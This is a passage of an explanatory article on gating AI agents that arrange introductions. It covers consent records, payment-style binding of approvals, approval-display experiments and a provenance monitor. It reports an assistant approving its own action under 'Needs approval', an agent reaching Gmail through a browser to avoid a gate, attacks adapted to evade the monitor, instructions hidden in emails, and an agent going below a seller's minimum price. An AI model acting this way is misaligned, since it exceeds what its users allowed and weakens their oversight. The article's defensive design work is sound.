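None of this establishes whether the message should be sent. If the software wrongly recorded that Carol agreed, it would still send her Bob's name, and the key would only prevent it from doing so twice.

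### What existing permission systems offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) of the University of Washington surveyed how well current systems let users control what an agent may do. Between April and early June 2026, they reviewed 21 proposed systems, most of them from research papers, and tried five commercial agents.

They found three aims that recur in the proposals. Twelve systems try to reduce the work of setting permissions, for instance by letting users write rules in plain language or by predicting the rules from context. Eleven use precise, formal rules. Twelve enforce the rules predictably, with ordinary program code or by asking the user, rather than leaving the decision to an AI model. Each system pursues at least one aim, but none fully achieves all three.

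For introductions, predictable enforcement matters most. Predicting a permission from the user's habits may work for questions such as which folder an agent can read. But Alice's past introductions can't show whether Bob has agreed to this one, so predicting his consent would be a mistake. Ordinary code can look up his answer instead.

None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Michael and Roesner argue that such a proof would be worth the effort because this code is a relatively small part of an agent. In an introduction gate, the code that compares a joint message with three recorded approvals could likewise be short enough for a programmer to test nearly every case, which nobody can do for the language model.

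Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. An introduction needs this ability because Alice, Bob or Carol may withdraw before the joint message goes out. The survey covers permissions given by the agent's user, and its categories don't include consent from someone like Bob, who doesn't use the agent and may not know it exists.

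The commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds but had other problems.

| Agent | How it handled permission | What Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | The user sets each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself |
| Claude Cowork | It asks for access to a folder | Old sessions kept their access, and the user could not withdraw it within the app |
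| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asks before every action that needs permission | They found no way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | The user cannot set permissions for its remote browser | It used Gmail without asking |
| Codex | It asks by default; the user can turn on automatic review by an AI model | Automatic review applied to every tool in the session |

ChatGPT's two modes show how an assistant can get around a gate. In chat mode, the agent needed the user's permission to open Gmail. In agent mode, it could reach the same mailbox through a browser without that permission. A developer would create the same gap by putting a gate on the email tool but also giving the assistant a browser logged in to Alice's mail.

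In the Claude test, the researchers set email draft creation to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking, and the technical log marked the call as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. This harmed nobody, because a draft stays in the user's own mailbox, and they do not report that Claude sent an email without approval. The companies do not publish how their permission systems work internally and may have changed them since.

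When the researchers asked Claude why it had not waited, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. This explanation, like the one Yue's agent gave, is weak evidence of the actual cause. But an assistant that did infer permission this way would be dangerous for introductions. Alice's first message is likely to be "Please introduce Bob to Carol", and the assistant could take that as permission to send the joint message before Bob or Carol had heard from Alice.

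## Payment approvals tied to amount and payee, and how to check consent the same way

If Alice asks an assistant, "Please introduce Bob to Carol," and it takes this as permission to send the joint message, it is using her approval for something she did not approve. Banks face the same problem with online payments. A customer who confirms a payment of €40 to a bookshop has not agreed to pay €4,000 to a stranger, so European law requires banks' software to tie the customer's approval to the amount and payee.

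### Dynamic linking

When a customer pays online in the EU, her bank normally has to identify her by at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password she knows and a phone she owns. The check produces an authentication code, which may be a number she types in or a signature her banking app sends in the background. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) ties that code to a single payment, a requirement known as dynamic linking.

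- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The bank may accept the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

According to the regulation's preamble, the reason is that remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. Suppose a malicious program on the customer's computer replaces the bookshop's account number with a thief's just after she confirms. A code that proved only that she was present would also work for the thief's payment, but a linked code fails because the payee is no longer the one she saw.

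The regulation leaves the technique to the banks. In one simple design, the customer's phone holds a secret key k and calculates

code = f(k, amount, payee, n),

where n is a number that the bank uses only once. The bank does the same calculation with the payment it is about to make and compares the results. If anyone has changed the amount or the payee, the two codes differ.

A bank may accept each code only once, so a thief can't reuse an old one. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering, since a correct code is of little use if the screen showed the wrong payee. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees.

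Dynamic linking does not help a customer who has been fooled about the payee. If a fraudster persuades her that his account belongs to the bookshop, she sees his account number, approves it and produces a valid code.

Banks may also skip the full procedure for some online payments of up to €30, because little money is at stake. Introductions have no obvious equivalent of a small payment, because disclosing just a name can cause the full harm.

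### Binding Alice's approval to one message

Binding means tying an approval to one exact action, so that any change to the action cancels the approval. A bank can bind an approval to just the amount and payee because they determine how much money moves and where it goes. In the joint message, the text and recipients correspond to the amount and payee. But any sentence in an email can disclose something, and so can the subject line, a blind copy or an attachment, so the software has to bind the approval to the whole message.

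A hash function makes this easy. It turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. If Alice approved message m and the software is about to send message m′, it calculates both fingerprints and sends the email only if

H(m) = H(m′).

The chance that two different messages have the same fingerprint by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷. Changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint, which matters because a single typing error can turn "Bob is not looking for a job" into "Bob is now looking for a job".

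The comparison can also be too strict. If Alice's mail program adds her signature or breaks the lines differently, the fingerprints will differ even though the meaning is the same. If the software asked Alice to approve the message again each time, she would soon stop reading it. The software should add the signature and format the message first, then show her the result and take the fingerprint of that version.

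*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited agent software and found that the action carried out could differ from the approved one in four of the eight systems where this could be measured. Binding the approval to the exact action prevents that mismatch, but Alice could still miss a mistake in the message she approves. Whether she notices it depends partly on what the approval screen shows her.

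### How the Agent Payments Protocol records an approval

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies binding to purchases by AI agents. In April 2026, Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure sign-in (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). A working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa will develop it further. The current version, 0.2, is a pre-release (The Paypers, *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*), so details may change.

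AP2 stores an approval in a mandate, a signed data file that records what the user has authorised. Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy these goods, and the payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes what happens when the user is present.

1. The shop sends the agent a signed statement of the order.
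2. The agent prepares the contents of both mandates, which include a hash of that order.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary program code without a language model, shows the contents to the user.
4. If she agrees, the software creates the signed mandates and gives them to the agent.
5. The payment companies check the payment mandate, and the shop checks that the checkout mandate matches its order. Each side returns a receipt.

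In an example from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the user confirms the purchase of one adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. If the agent tried to use her approval to buy two rabbits, the new order's hash would not match the hash in the mandate, and the shop would have to reject the order.

Every check must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. This applies even when a shop uses a language model to talk to the agent. If the company behind the agent signs the mandates, it must also keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, because an agent with the key could approve its own purchases.

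The user can approve a set of limits in advance, which the protocol calls an open mandate, so she does not have to be present for each purchase. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one specific purchase and presents both mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits available for payments, including permitted payees, a price range, and earliest and latest dates. If the software that checks a purchase finds a limit it does not recognise, it must treat that limit as violated. The specification also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

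Consent to an introduction is much like an open mandate. Bob answers the consent request before anyone has written the joint message, so he cannot approve its exact text. He agrees to limits: Alice may name him to one founder, with certain details, for a conversation about a job, until a certain date. Alice later approves the finished text, as a user would approve a closed mandate. The software must then check that the message is the one Alice approved and stays within the limits Bob and Carol each set.

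AP2 suggests that its authorisation model could serve purposes other than payments, but a developer would have to adapt it for introductions. A mandate records the approval of the agent's own user, whereas Bob and Carol do not use Alice's assistant and have no software that signs mandates for it. The evidence of their consent is an ordinary email, which is easier to fake than a digital signature and much harder for software to interpret.

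### The fields of a consent record

A consent record stores that email's details as entries that code can compare. Suppose Alice's assistant wrote to Bob on 2 February and he agreed two days later.

| Field | Bob's entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Bob, writing from his private address | A colleague's reply counts as Bob's. |
| To be named to whom | Carol, whom Bob knows only as "a founder who is building a payments company" | The software uses his consent to introduce him to Dan. |
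| Which details | Name, private email address, experience with payment systems | The joint message mentions his current employer. |
| For what purpose | One conversation about a job | Carol's company adds him to a mailing list. |
| Request answered | The consent request of 2 February, with its exact text | Nobody can tell what his "yes" referred to. |
| Time of the answer | 4 February, 18:40 | The software cannot tell whether another message came before or after it. |
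| Expiry | 31 March | His consent still counts after he has found another job. |
| Conditions | None | The software sends the message too early, or to someone he excluded. |
| Source record | The mail system's identifier for his reply | The software has to trust the other entries. |

A payment mandate has similar entries for the payee, amount and order, and may include creation and expiry times. It does not need a pointer to a source record because the signed mandate is the original. Bob's consent record is a copy that software made from his email, so it can contain mistakes. The Aries protocol's response, which has a true-or-false field, would record even less of what he meant.

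ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023), also known as TS 27560, is an international specification for recording people's consent to an organisation's use of their personal data. It covers the record the organisation keeps and a "consent receipt" it gives to the person, but does not specify how organisations should exchange either one. StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies* lists managing the life cycle of consent among the specification's aims and notes that it was under revision in July 2026.

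Most of the fields in Bob's record would fit this general scheme, and a company could use the record to meet its legal duty to prove consent. The field that identifies Carol is difficult because the specification is designed for an organisation and the person whose data it uses, whereas Alice's assistant has to hide Carol's identity from Bob. If the assistant sends Bob a receipt, it must leave out Carol's entry and repeat only the description he has already read.

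A receipt would still be useful, because it would let Bob correct a mistake before it does any harm. It could say, "You've agreed that I may give your name and private address to the founder I described, until 31 March." But Bob would have another email to read, so Alice might send receipts only for introductions in which someone has a lot to lose.

### Checking consent before each send

Suppose Bob and Carol have both agreed and Alice has approved the joint message. Before sending it, the code runs the first six steps for Bob and again for Carol, then runs the seventh once. If any step fails, the code holds the message.

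1. **Fetch the source record.** The code retrieves the person's reply from the mail system. It ignores anything the assistant has written about that reply.
2. **Did the right person reply?** The sender's address must be the one the request went to. The mail system must also have verified that the message came from a server authorised to send for that address.
3. **Did they reply to this request?** The reply must be later than the request and belong to the same thread, or contain its reference number.
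4. **Is it a yes?** The code removes any quoted text, so that only the person's own words count.
5. **Does the yes cover what this message discloses?** Each recipient, each personal detail and the purpose must match the consent record.
6. **Has it expired, or has the person withdrawn it?** The code compares the date with the record, then fetches new mail and looks for anything the person has sent since agreeing.
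7. **Are the text and recipients the ones Alice approved?** The fingerprint of the message must match the one from her approval.

Code can compare addresses, dates and fingerprints without a language model, but deciding whether a reply means yes requires one. The developer can give that task to a separate model that receives only the request and the reply, and returns "yes", "no" or "unclear" with the words it relied on. The code then checks that those words appear in the part of the email that Bob wrote. This catches a yes that the model made up or took from the quoted request below his reply, but it does not prove that the model interpreted his reply correctly.

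Matching the details is easier if the code inserted the names and addresses itself, because their positions in the text are then known. Sentences that Alice or the model wrote are harder to check, because they can indirectly reveal things Bob has not agreed to share. A second model could flag such sentences, but the main protection is Alice reading them herself.

The code can hold the introduction whenever Bob sends a new email, until Alice has read that email. This way, the code doesn't have to detect whether Bob is withdrawing consent. Sometimes the email will be about a birthday dinner and the delay will have been unnecessary, but it will last a few hours at most.

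Before a consent request that names nobody, the code only has to confirm Alice's approval and look for an earlier objection from the reader.

### Replies that are hard to read

Suppose Bob answers, "Sure, who is it?" The reply comes from his address and is in the right thread, so only its meaning is in doubt. He may be agreeing to the introduction, or he may want to hear the name before deciding. The software should record the reply as unclear and show it to Alice.

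Bob is also asking for something that Alice may not be free to tell him. If Carol has consented to be named first, the assistant can draft an answer with her name, and Bob can decide with better information. Otherwise it can draft, "I can't say until you've both agreed. Would you like to go ahead on the description alone?" Bob's next reply answers this new question, so the consent record has to point to both messages.

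If Bob answers "Yes, but not before March", he may not want anyone to know about him before then, or he may just be too busy to meet. If he is only busy, Alice could introduce him at once. Unless Alice asks him which he meant, the software should assume he doesn't want anyone to know about him yet, which delays the introduction by a few weeks at most. The consent record lists the condition as an earliest date of 1 March, similar to the "not_before" entry in the payment mandate's limits.

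The condition can also conflict with the expiry of Carol's consent. Suppose she agrees on 11 February and her consent expires on 28 February. The joint message must be sent on a day when both consents are valid, so no earlier than the later start date, 1 March, and no later than the earlier expiry date, 28 February. No day meets both limits. The software can work this out as soon as it has both replies, and it should tell Alice then so that she can ask Carol again in the words of the original request.

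A third kind of reply comes from someone other than the person Alice asked. Carol's office manager writes from a shared company address, "Carol says yes, go ahead." This may well be true, but the software cannot tell whether Carol saw the request, and her business partner might also read that mailbox. The software should hold the introduction until Carol replies herself. If she wants her office manager to answer for her, she can say so once from her own address, and the consent record can cite both emails.

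A reply from Bob's AI agent may not mean that Bob has consented. If the agent writes "Bob would be delighted", it might be guessing from his calendar and old emails, which is as unreliable as a guess by Alice's own assistant. Checking the sender's address won't help if the agent writes from Bob's mailbox. Alice can ask Bob in her request to answer personally, but she can't be sure that he did.

An automatic reply can be mistaken for consent. "Thank you for your message. I'm away until 3 March and will be glad to reply when I'm back" comes from the right address, in the right thread, and includes the word "glad". Many mail systems mark such replies in a hidden field, which the code can check before passing the text to a model. If the mark is missing, the model should still recognize that the email doesn't answer the question. An automatic reply is neither a yes nor a no, so the reply-by date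 stays the same. Alice may want to extend it, since Bob has probably not read the request.

### A withdrawal minutes before sending

Bob may also change his mind after a clear yes. Suppose Carol agrees on the morning of 11 February, and the software checks Bob's consent then and finds it valid. At 14:58 he writes, "Sorry, please hold off. My manager has heard something." Alice approves the joint message at 15:00, before seeing his email. Software that relied on the morning's check would send the message, but software that fetches new mail immediately before sending would find Bob's email and stop.

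Even then, a small gap remains between the last look at the mailbox and the moment of sending.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15:02:00 | The software fetches new mail and finds nothing from Bob. |
| 15:02:01 | Bob sends his withdrawal. |
| 15:02:03 | The software sends the joint message. |
| 15:02:06 | Bob's email reaches Alice's mailbox. |

No check could have prevented this, because Bob's email was still on its way. Waiting ten minutes before the final check would catch this email, but it would only move the gap to ten minutes later. The developer can still keep the gap to a few seconds, whereas checking hours in advance would leave it open for hours.

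It is better to tell Bob in the original request that he can withdraw until the introduction goes out, and that it may go out at any time once he has agreed. If the assistant instead told him when it was going to send the message, he would know how long he had to withdraw, but he would also learn that Carol had agreed, since the introduction goes ahead only if she has said yes. If Bob then withdrew, he would know that an interested founder had been waiting for him.

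### Free text or a fixed choice

A developer could avoid many of these ambiguities by putting a yes link and a no link in the request. Software would then record a fixed choice without needing a model to interpret it, although links have problems of their own.

| What happens | When a model reads Bob's email | When a link records his choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob adds a condition | The model can record it, but may miss it | He has nowhere to put it |
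| Bob says yes to something else | The model may take it as consent | The link belongs to one request, so no confusion arises |
| Bob forwards the request to a colleague | A reply from the colleague's address fails the check | The colleague can choose for him |
| A security program opens every link in the email | Nothing | The software may record a yes that nobody gave |
| Bob taps the wrong answer | This cannot happen | The software records the wrong answer |
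| The email contains instructions aimed at the model | The model may follow them | Nothing |

The developer can deal with the security program by having the link open a page where Bob has to press a button. The page can have a box for conditions, but then somebody or something has to read what he writes there. A link may also put Bob off, because he was expecting a note from a friend, and an email that asks him to open an unfamiliar page looks like a scam.

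A model that reads free text needs a rule for when to ask again. Let p be the probability that a reply really means yes, L the harm of naming Bob without his consent, and a the cost of asking him one more question. Treating the reply as a yes has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, so it is better than asking again only if

(1 − p) × L < a, which is the same as p > 1 − a/L.

If wrongly naming Bob is 200 times as bad as bothering him with another question, p, the probability that he has consented, has to be above 1 − 1/200, or 99.5 per cent. "Yes, please introduce us" probably meets that threshold, but "Sounds interesting!" does not. These numbers are illustrative, and a model's estimate of p may be wrong, so a developer should test its estimates on real replies before relying on them.

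Card companies have the same trouble with vague instructions. American Express plans to protect customers against some mistakes by AI shopping agents, provided the agent has sent it proof of what the customer wanted. The company may reject a claim if that intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). Alice's assistant can ask Bob what he meant, which is usually easy because he is Alice's friend.

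A prepared reply combines the advantages of both methods. The request contains a link that opens a new email on Bob's phone, already addressed to Alice, with the sentence "Yes, you may introduce me to the founder you described" and a reference number. Bob can edit the text before sending it. His email comes from his own address and serves as the source record. The software can recognise the unchanged sentence without a model. If Bob adds "but not before March", the wording no longer matches, so the software passes his reply to the model and then to Alice.

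## An experiment on what the approver is shown

Binding, which ties Alice's approval to one exact message, stops the software from sending anything else. It does not help her if the message looks harmless and does damage only because of something the assistant did days earlier. In November, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment on whether a better approval screen helps people notice such cases.

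### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

In their example, the user has approved an auditor as a recipient of files but has also said that certain data must never leave. The agent builds a new file from that data, and several steps later it asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which each action looks acceptable by itself but together the actions do something the user has forbidden.

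Messages can combine in the same way. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes a single reply that lets someone deduce a hidden fact from two or more replies that reveal one only when combined. Alice might catch the first kind of leak by reading the reply carefully, but to catch the second she has to remember the other messages or see them on the screen.

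Checking each action separately does not solve this. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that in 22 of 60 runs, one agent's combined disclosures exceeded the user's consent. This happened in 20 of 60 runs when a guard checked each action against the task's purpose, and in none when a guard added up the disclosures.

### Four displays and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and asked each of them to approve or reject 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each person used one of four displays, with 20 people per display.

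The simplest display showed the next action, as an ordinary approval prompt does. A fuller prompt gave reviewers more help but did not include the complete history. A third display was a log of the evidence from earlier steps in chronological order.

The fourth display was the researchers' own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL). It contained the same evidence as the log but organised it around what would happen if the reviewer said yes. It restated what the user wanted, tied the review to the exact action, and described the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. Each claim linked to the evidence so the reviewer could check it.

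| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Next action only | 66 of 120 | 55.0% |
| Fuller prompt | 52 of 120 | 43.3% |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 | 32.5% |
| CCL | 29 of 120 | 24.2% |

People who saw only the next action stopped slightly fewer than half of the unsafe requests. Even with CCL, people approved almost one in four unsafe requests, so a developer could not rely on the screen alone to protect Carol.

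CCL users approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than log users, so general caution may explain part of the difference in unsafe approvals. But CCL users also scored higher on the study's measure of comprehension and decided faster, and caution alone would not have produced either result.

### The same evidence in a different arrangement

The comparison between the log and CCL is the most informative because both contain the same evidence, so it tests whether the arrangement also matters. Going from the bare prompt to the log accounts for 27 of the 37 unsafe approvals that separate the bare prompt from CCL, but that improvement is unsurprising because the log gives people facts they did not have before.

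Hossain and colleagues estimate that, after statistical adjustment, CCL reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Under their model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true difference lies between 19.7 points fewer and 3.8 points more (the 95 per cent credible interval). CCL may therefore reduce unsafe approvals substantially, barely change them or increase them slightly.

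The interval still contains some information. If the model's estimates follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is

(19.7 + 3.8) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 6.0 points.

The estimate is then 7.9/6.0, or about 1.3, standard deviations from zero, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 90 per cent that CCL helps at least a little. That would be enough reason to choose CCL over a log if both cost the same to build, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular size of benefit.

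The interval is wide mainly because the groups were small. One careless person could add about six unsafe approvals to a group's total, and the log and CCL groups differed by only ten. With four times as many people, the interval around the same difference would be about half as wide and would exclude zero. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory, so the experiment should be repeated with an analysis plan fixed beforehand.

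CCL did not reduce approvals of unsafe requests that depended on a chain of several intermediate steps. There were 30 of these in each group, and log users and CCL users both approved 7. Of the other 90 unsafe requests in each group, log users approved 32 and CCL users 22. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed to explain a long chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

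### How the monitor traces what went into a file

CCL can describe a consequence only if software has already worked it out. A separate program, the monitor, does this by recording what the agent used to make each file. In its simplest form, such tracing follows one rule. If the agent makes file f from files f₁ to fₖ, then

sources(f) = sources(f₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(fₖ),

which means that a new file inherits all the sources of the files that went into it. Suppose the agent copies figures from a forbidden spreadsheet into a summary and then pastes the summary into a report. The spreadsheet remains among the report's sources, even if the report never mentions it.

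The monitor also records what the agent has done so far in the task and compares the next action with the user's restrictions. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means the record is too incomplete to decide.

To test the monitor, the researchers scripted 120 points at which an agent was about to break a rule and 120 similar points at which the action was legitimate. The monitor caught 107 violations (89.2 per cent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It did better when the violation was evident from the action itself (38 of 40) than when the violation depended on earlier steps (69 of 80).

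They then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. The table shows the results for one of the two agents they tested.

| Version of the monitor | History-dependent violations caught | False alarms | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| Without comparison to the user's restrictions | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
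| Without the running record of the task | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |

Results were worst without the running record. The record is also the most important part for an introduction, because two emails to Bob may have no file in common.

The last column comes from a separate test in which the monitor worked as a gate, blocking every action that it classified as a violation or could not classify. The agents were two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with 120 malicious and 120 legitimate runs each. The gate reduced the number of malicious runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. It also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed, from 104 to 100 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen.

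The monitor doesn't call a language model and typically took 24 milliseconds per check, so an assistant could run it before every message. But against a fixed set of attacks adapted to evade it, the monitor caught only 60 of the 80 history-dependent violations, and unsafe actions rose from 6 to 12.

These results depend on the monitor seeing everything the agent does. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80. Unsafe actions rose only from 6 to 8, because the gate also blocked whatever the monitor could not judge. But the agent completed 76.7 per cent of its legitimate tasks, down from 83.3 per cent with the full record.

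### Two descriptions of Carol

Suppose Carol has not agreed to be named to anyone, and nobody outside her company knows that she is hiring. On Monday, Alice approves a consent request that describes Carol to Bob as "a founder who is building a payments company". Bob asks what the founder did before. On Thursday, the assistant drafts the answer "She trained as a doctor", and Alice approves that too.

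In this invented example, Bob looks through a public directory of 240 young companies in his city. Of the founders, 12 work on payments and 8 trained as doctors. Each message alone leaves him with at least eight candidates, but only Carol fits both. This is unsurprising, because if the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of other founders who share both is 11 × 7/239, or about 0.3. Bob doesn't have to do the search himself, since Lermen and colleagues showed that an AI agent can do the kind of matching that would take a human investigator hours.

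The four displays would have given Alice very different views of Thursday's reply.

| Display | What Alice would see | What she would have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Next action only | Bob's address and the text "She trained as a doctor" | That Monday's message matters, and what Bob can find out from the two together |
| Fuller prompt | The same, perhaps with a reminder not to name Carol | What Bob already knows, and what he can find out from the two messages together |
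| Chronological log | Monday's request, Bob's question and the new reply in order, with the founders who fit each message | That Carol is the only founder on both lists |
| CCL | "If you send this, Bob can work out that the founder is Carol. She has not agreed to that." Below it, the three counts (12, 8 and 1), with links to the messages and the directory | Whether the counts are right |

A reminder not to name Carol could mislead Alice, because she would look for a name in the draft and find none. The log contains the information she needs, but she has to compare two lists while approving a five-word email, whereas CCL makes the comparison for her.

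Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. It traces information but doesn't count the people who fit a description. A developer would have to combine it with a running count for each reader, as in the example of the forty engineers, and hold any draft that left too few candidates.

Other systems keep comparable records. The one in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) logs which private data each outside service has already received. *PlanTwin* (2026) gives every type of detail a cost, adds up the costs for each object across messages, and blocks further disclosure above a limit. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, makes details count for more when they occur together. If w is the weight of a type of detail and d the number of other types already on record, that type adds

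w × (1 + α × d)

to the score, where α sets how strongly combinations count. With α = 0.2, a location (weight 0.5) and an employer (0.3) would score 0.8 separately but 0.96 together.

Such weights are easy to apply but crude. "She works in Lisbon" and "she works in a village of 200 people" would add the same amount, although the village nearly identifies her. Counting candidates is better when a suitable list exists. Panjwani's evidence is also thin, since it comes from four invented conversations.

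A language model could instead judge whether a reader might combine the messages. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tried this in 119 scenarios, in which several agents each held a harmless piece of a fact and another agent questioned them in turn. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, two of the three models they tested blocked only 31 to 39 per cent of the sensitive questions. Asking the agents to consider what the questioner might be trying to learn raised this to between 89 and 97 per cent, but it also lowered the success rate of harmless requests from 65–76 per cent to 53–62 per cent. An assistant given the same instruction would refuse many of Bob's reasonable questions.

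The record should also include Bob's messages. If he asks, "Is she the one who trained as a doctor?", the assistant's draft might be just "Yes, that's right", and the revealing detail would be in his email. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports tests in which agents disclosed protected information in 25.9 per cent of the turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with at most 2.7 per cent of other kinds of turn. Early disclosure is a concern as well as slow accumulation. In the same tests, more than 60 per cent of first disclosures came between the first and third turns, and later turns added little, so Alice's first messages need the most careful check.

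Some of what Bob knows will never be in the record. Alice may have told him over lunch that the founder is an old friend from university, in which case the software's count would be too high. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a gate could pass "unknown" cases to the reviewer and state what evidence is missing, instead of silently blocking them. Here, the screen could prompt Alice to say whether she has told Bob anything else about the founder.

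### Faster reviews and false confidence

A screen that does more of the approvers' work can also make them too trusting. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person judged some answers with the existing display, which was a long list of the agent's steps and screenshots. They judged others with a new display that added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from both to the evidence.

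| Measure | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when people correctly spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy did not come from catching more errors. Participants were more confident when they accepted wrong answers with the new display. These results are also imprecise because there were so few participants. The interval for the change in confidence only just excludes zero, and the interval for time includes it.

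This is compatible with the CCL study because the summaries had different sources. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their checklist by hand from the agent's account. If that account wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. CCL takes its evidence from a monitor that the researchers assume is trustworthy. The CCL researchers warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and they say that testing deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries is a necessary next step.

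Alice might see a wrong summary, such as "12 founders fit this description", based on a two-year-old directory. She would then approve the reply faster than if she had seen no number. The screen should therefore show the source and date of the list, or show that the risk is unknown if there is no list. Ordinary program code should produce the count, since a drafting model that failed to detect the problem in its own message may fail again in the summary.

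Alice's confidence is also a poor guide to whether she has checked the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent and found that they were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Their checks were generic and did not test for the defect. Rereading a draft for tone and spelling is also a generic check, and "She trained as a doctor" would pass it.

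### When unsafe requests are rare

Half of the requests in the CCL study were unsafe, a far larger share than Alice would see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who labelled images missed fewer targets as targets became more common. The volunteers may therefore have been more alert than Alice would be after fifty harmless emails, and all four displays might do worse in ordinary use. Hossain and colleagues also note that professional reviewers, who rarely see violations, may behave differently from their volunteers.

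Alarms are also less reliable when violations are rare. In the monitor's test, 107 of 112 alarms were correct, but violations made up half of the cases. If 100 of 10,000 messages were violations and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 89 of them and raise about 412 false alarms (9,900 × 5/120). Only 89 of 501 alarms, or 18 per cent, would be correct. The real figure should be higher, because the researchers chose legitimate actions that closely resembled the violations, and most of Alice's emails would not. But if most warnings turn out to be false, she may start dismissing them unread, including the one about Carol.

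## A sale agreed under "always allow", and how often to ask

Many assistants let people who are tired of approval prompts give a standing permission, which is a single approval for a whole class of later actions, often through a button labeled "always allow". Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, chose that option in September 2026. Within a day, a stranger came to his home to collect a keyboard that Robb did not know he had sold.

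### The keyboard sale

Robb was trying out Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta had launched that month, and let it deal with buyers on Facebook Marketplace. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes his screenshots, which show a Logitech keyboard listed at CA$15. Muse sent a buyer the pickup location, and the buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 that evening. He arrived at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

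Most of the evidence comes from Robb. In a post quoted by Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address*, he wrote that Muse had given people his address and "agreed a lowball price", and that he heard about it only late that night. At first he said he hadn't approved the deal or the pickup.

He later went through the records with Meta's team and found that he had allowed Muse to message buyers automatically, according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026), on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Muse had offered him one-time or permanent permission, and he had picked "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained his pickup address, which he had entered himself. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he told the Associated Press he had still expected the agent to check with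 him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

Meta replied that its review had found no breach of its privacy controls, and said it would make the permission prompt clearer. It admitted an error over another item, for which Muse apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Muse went against an instruction in that case, but with the keyboard it seems to have stayed within a permission that was wider than Robb realised. Mint (2026) reports that Muse accepted $600 for the keyboard, but the keyboard was listed at CA$15, so the figure may belong to the other item.

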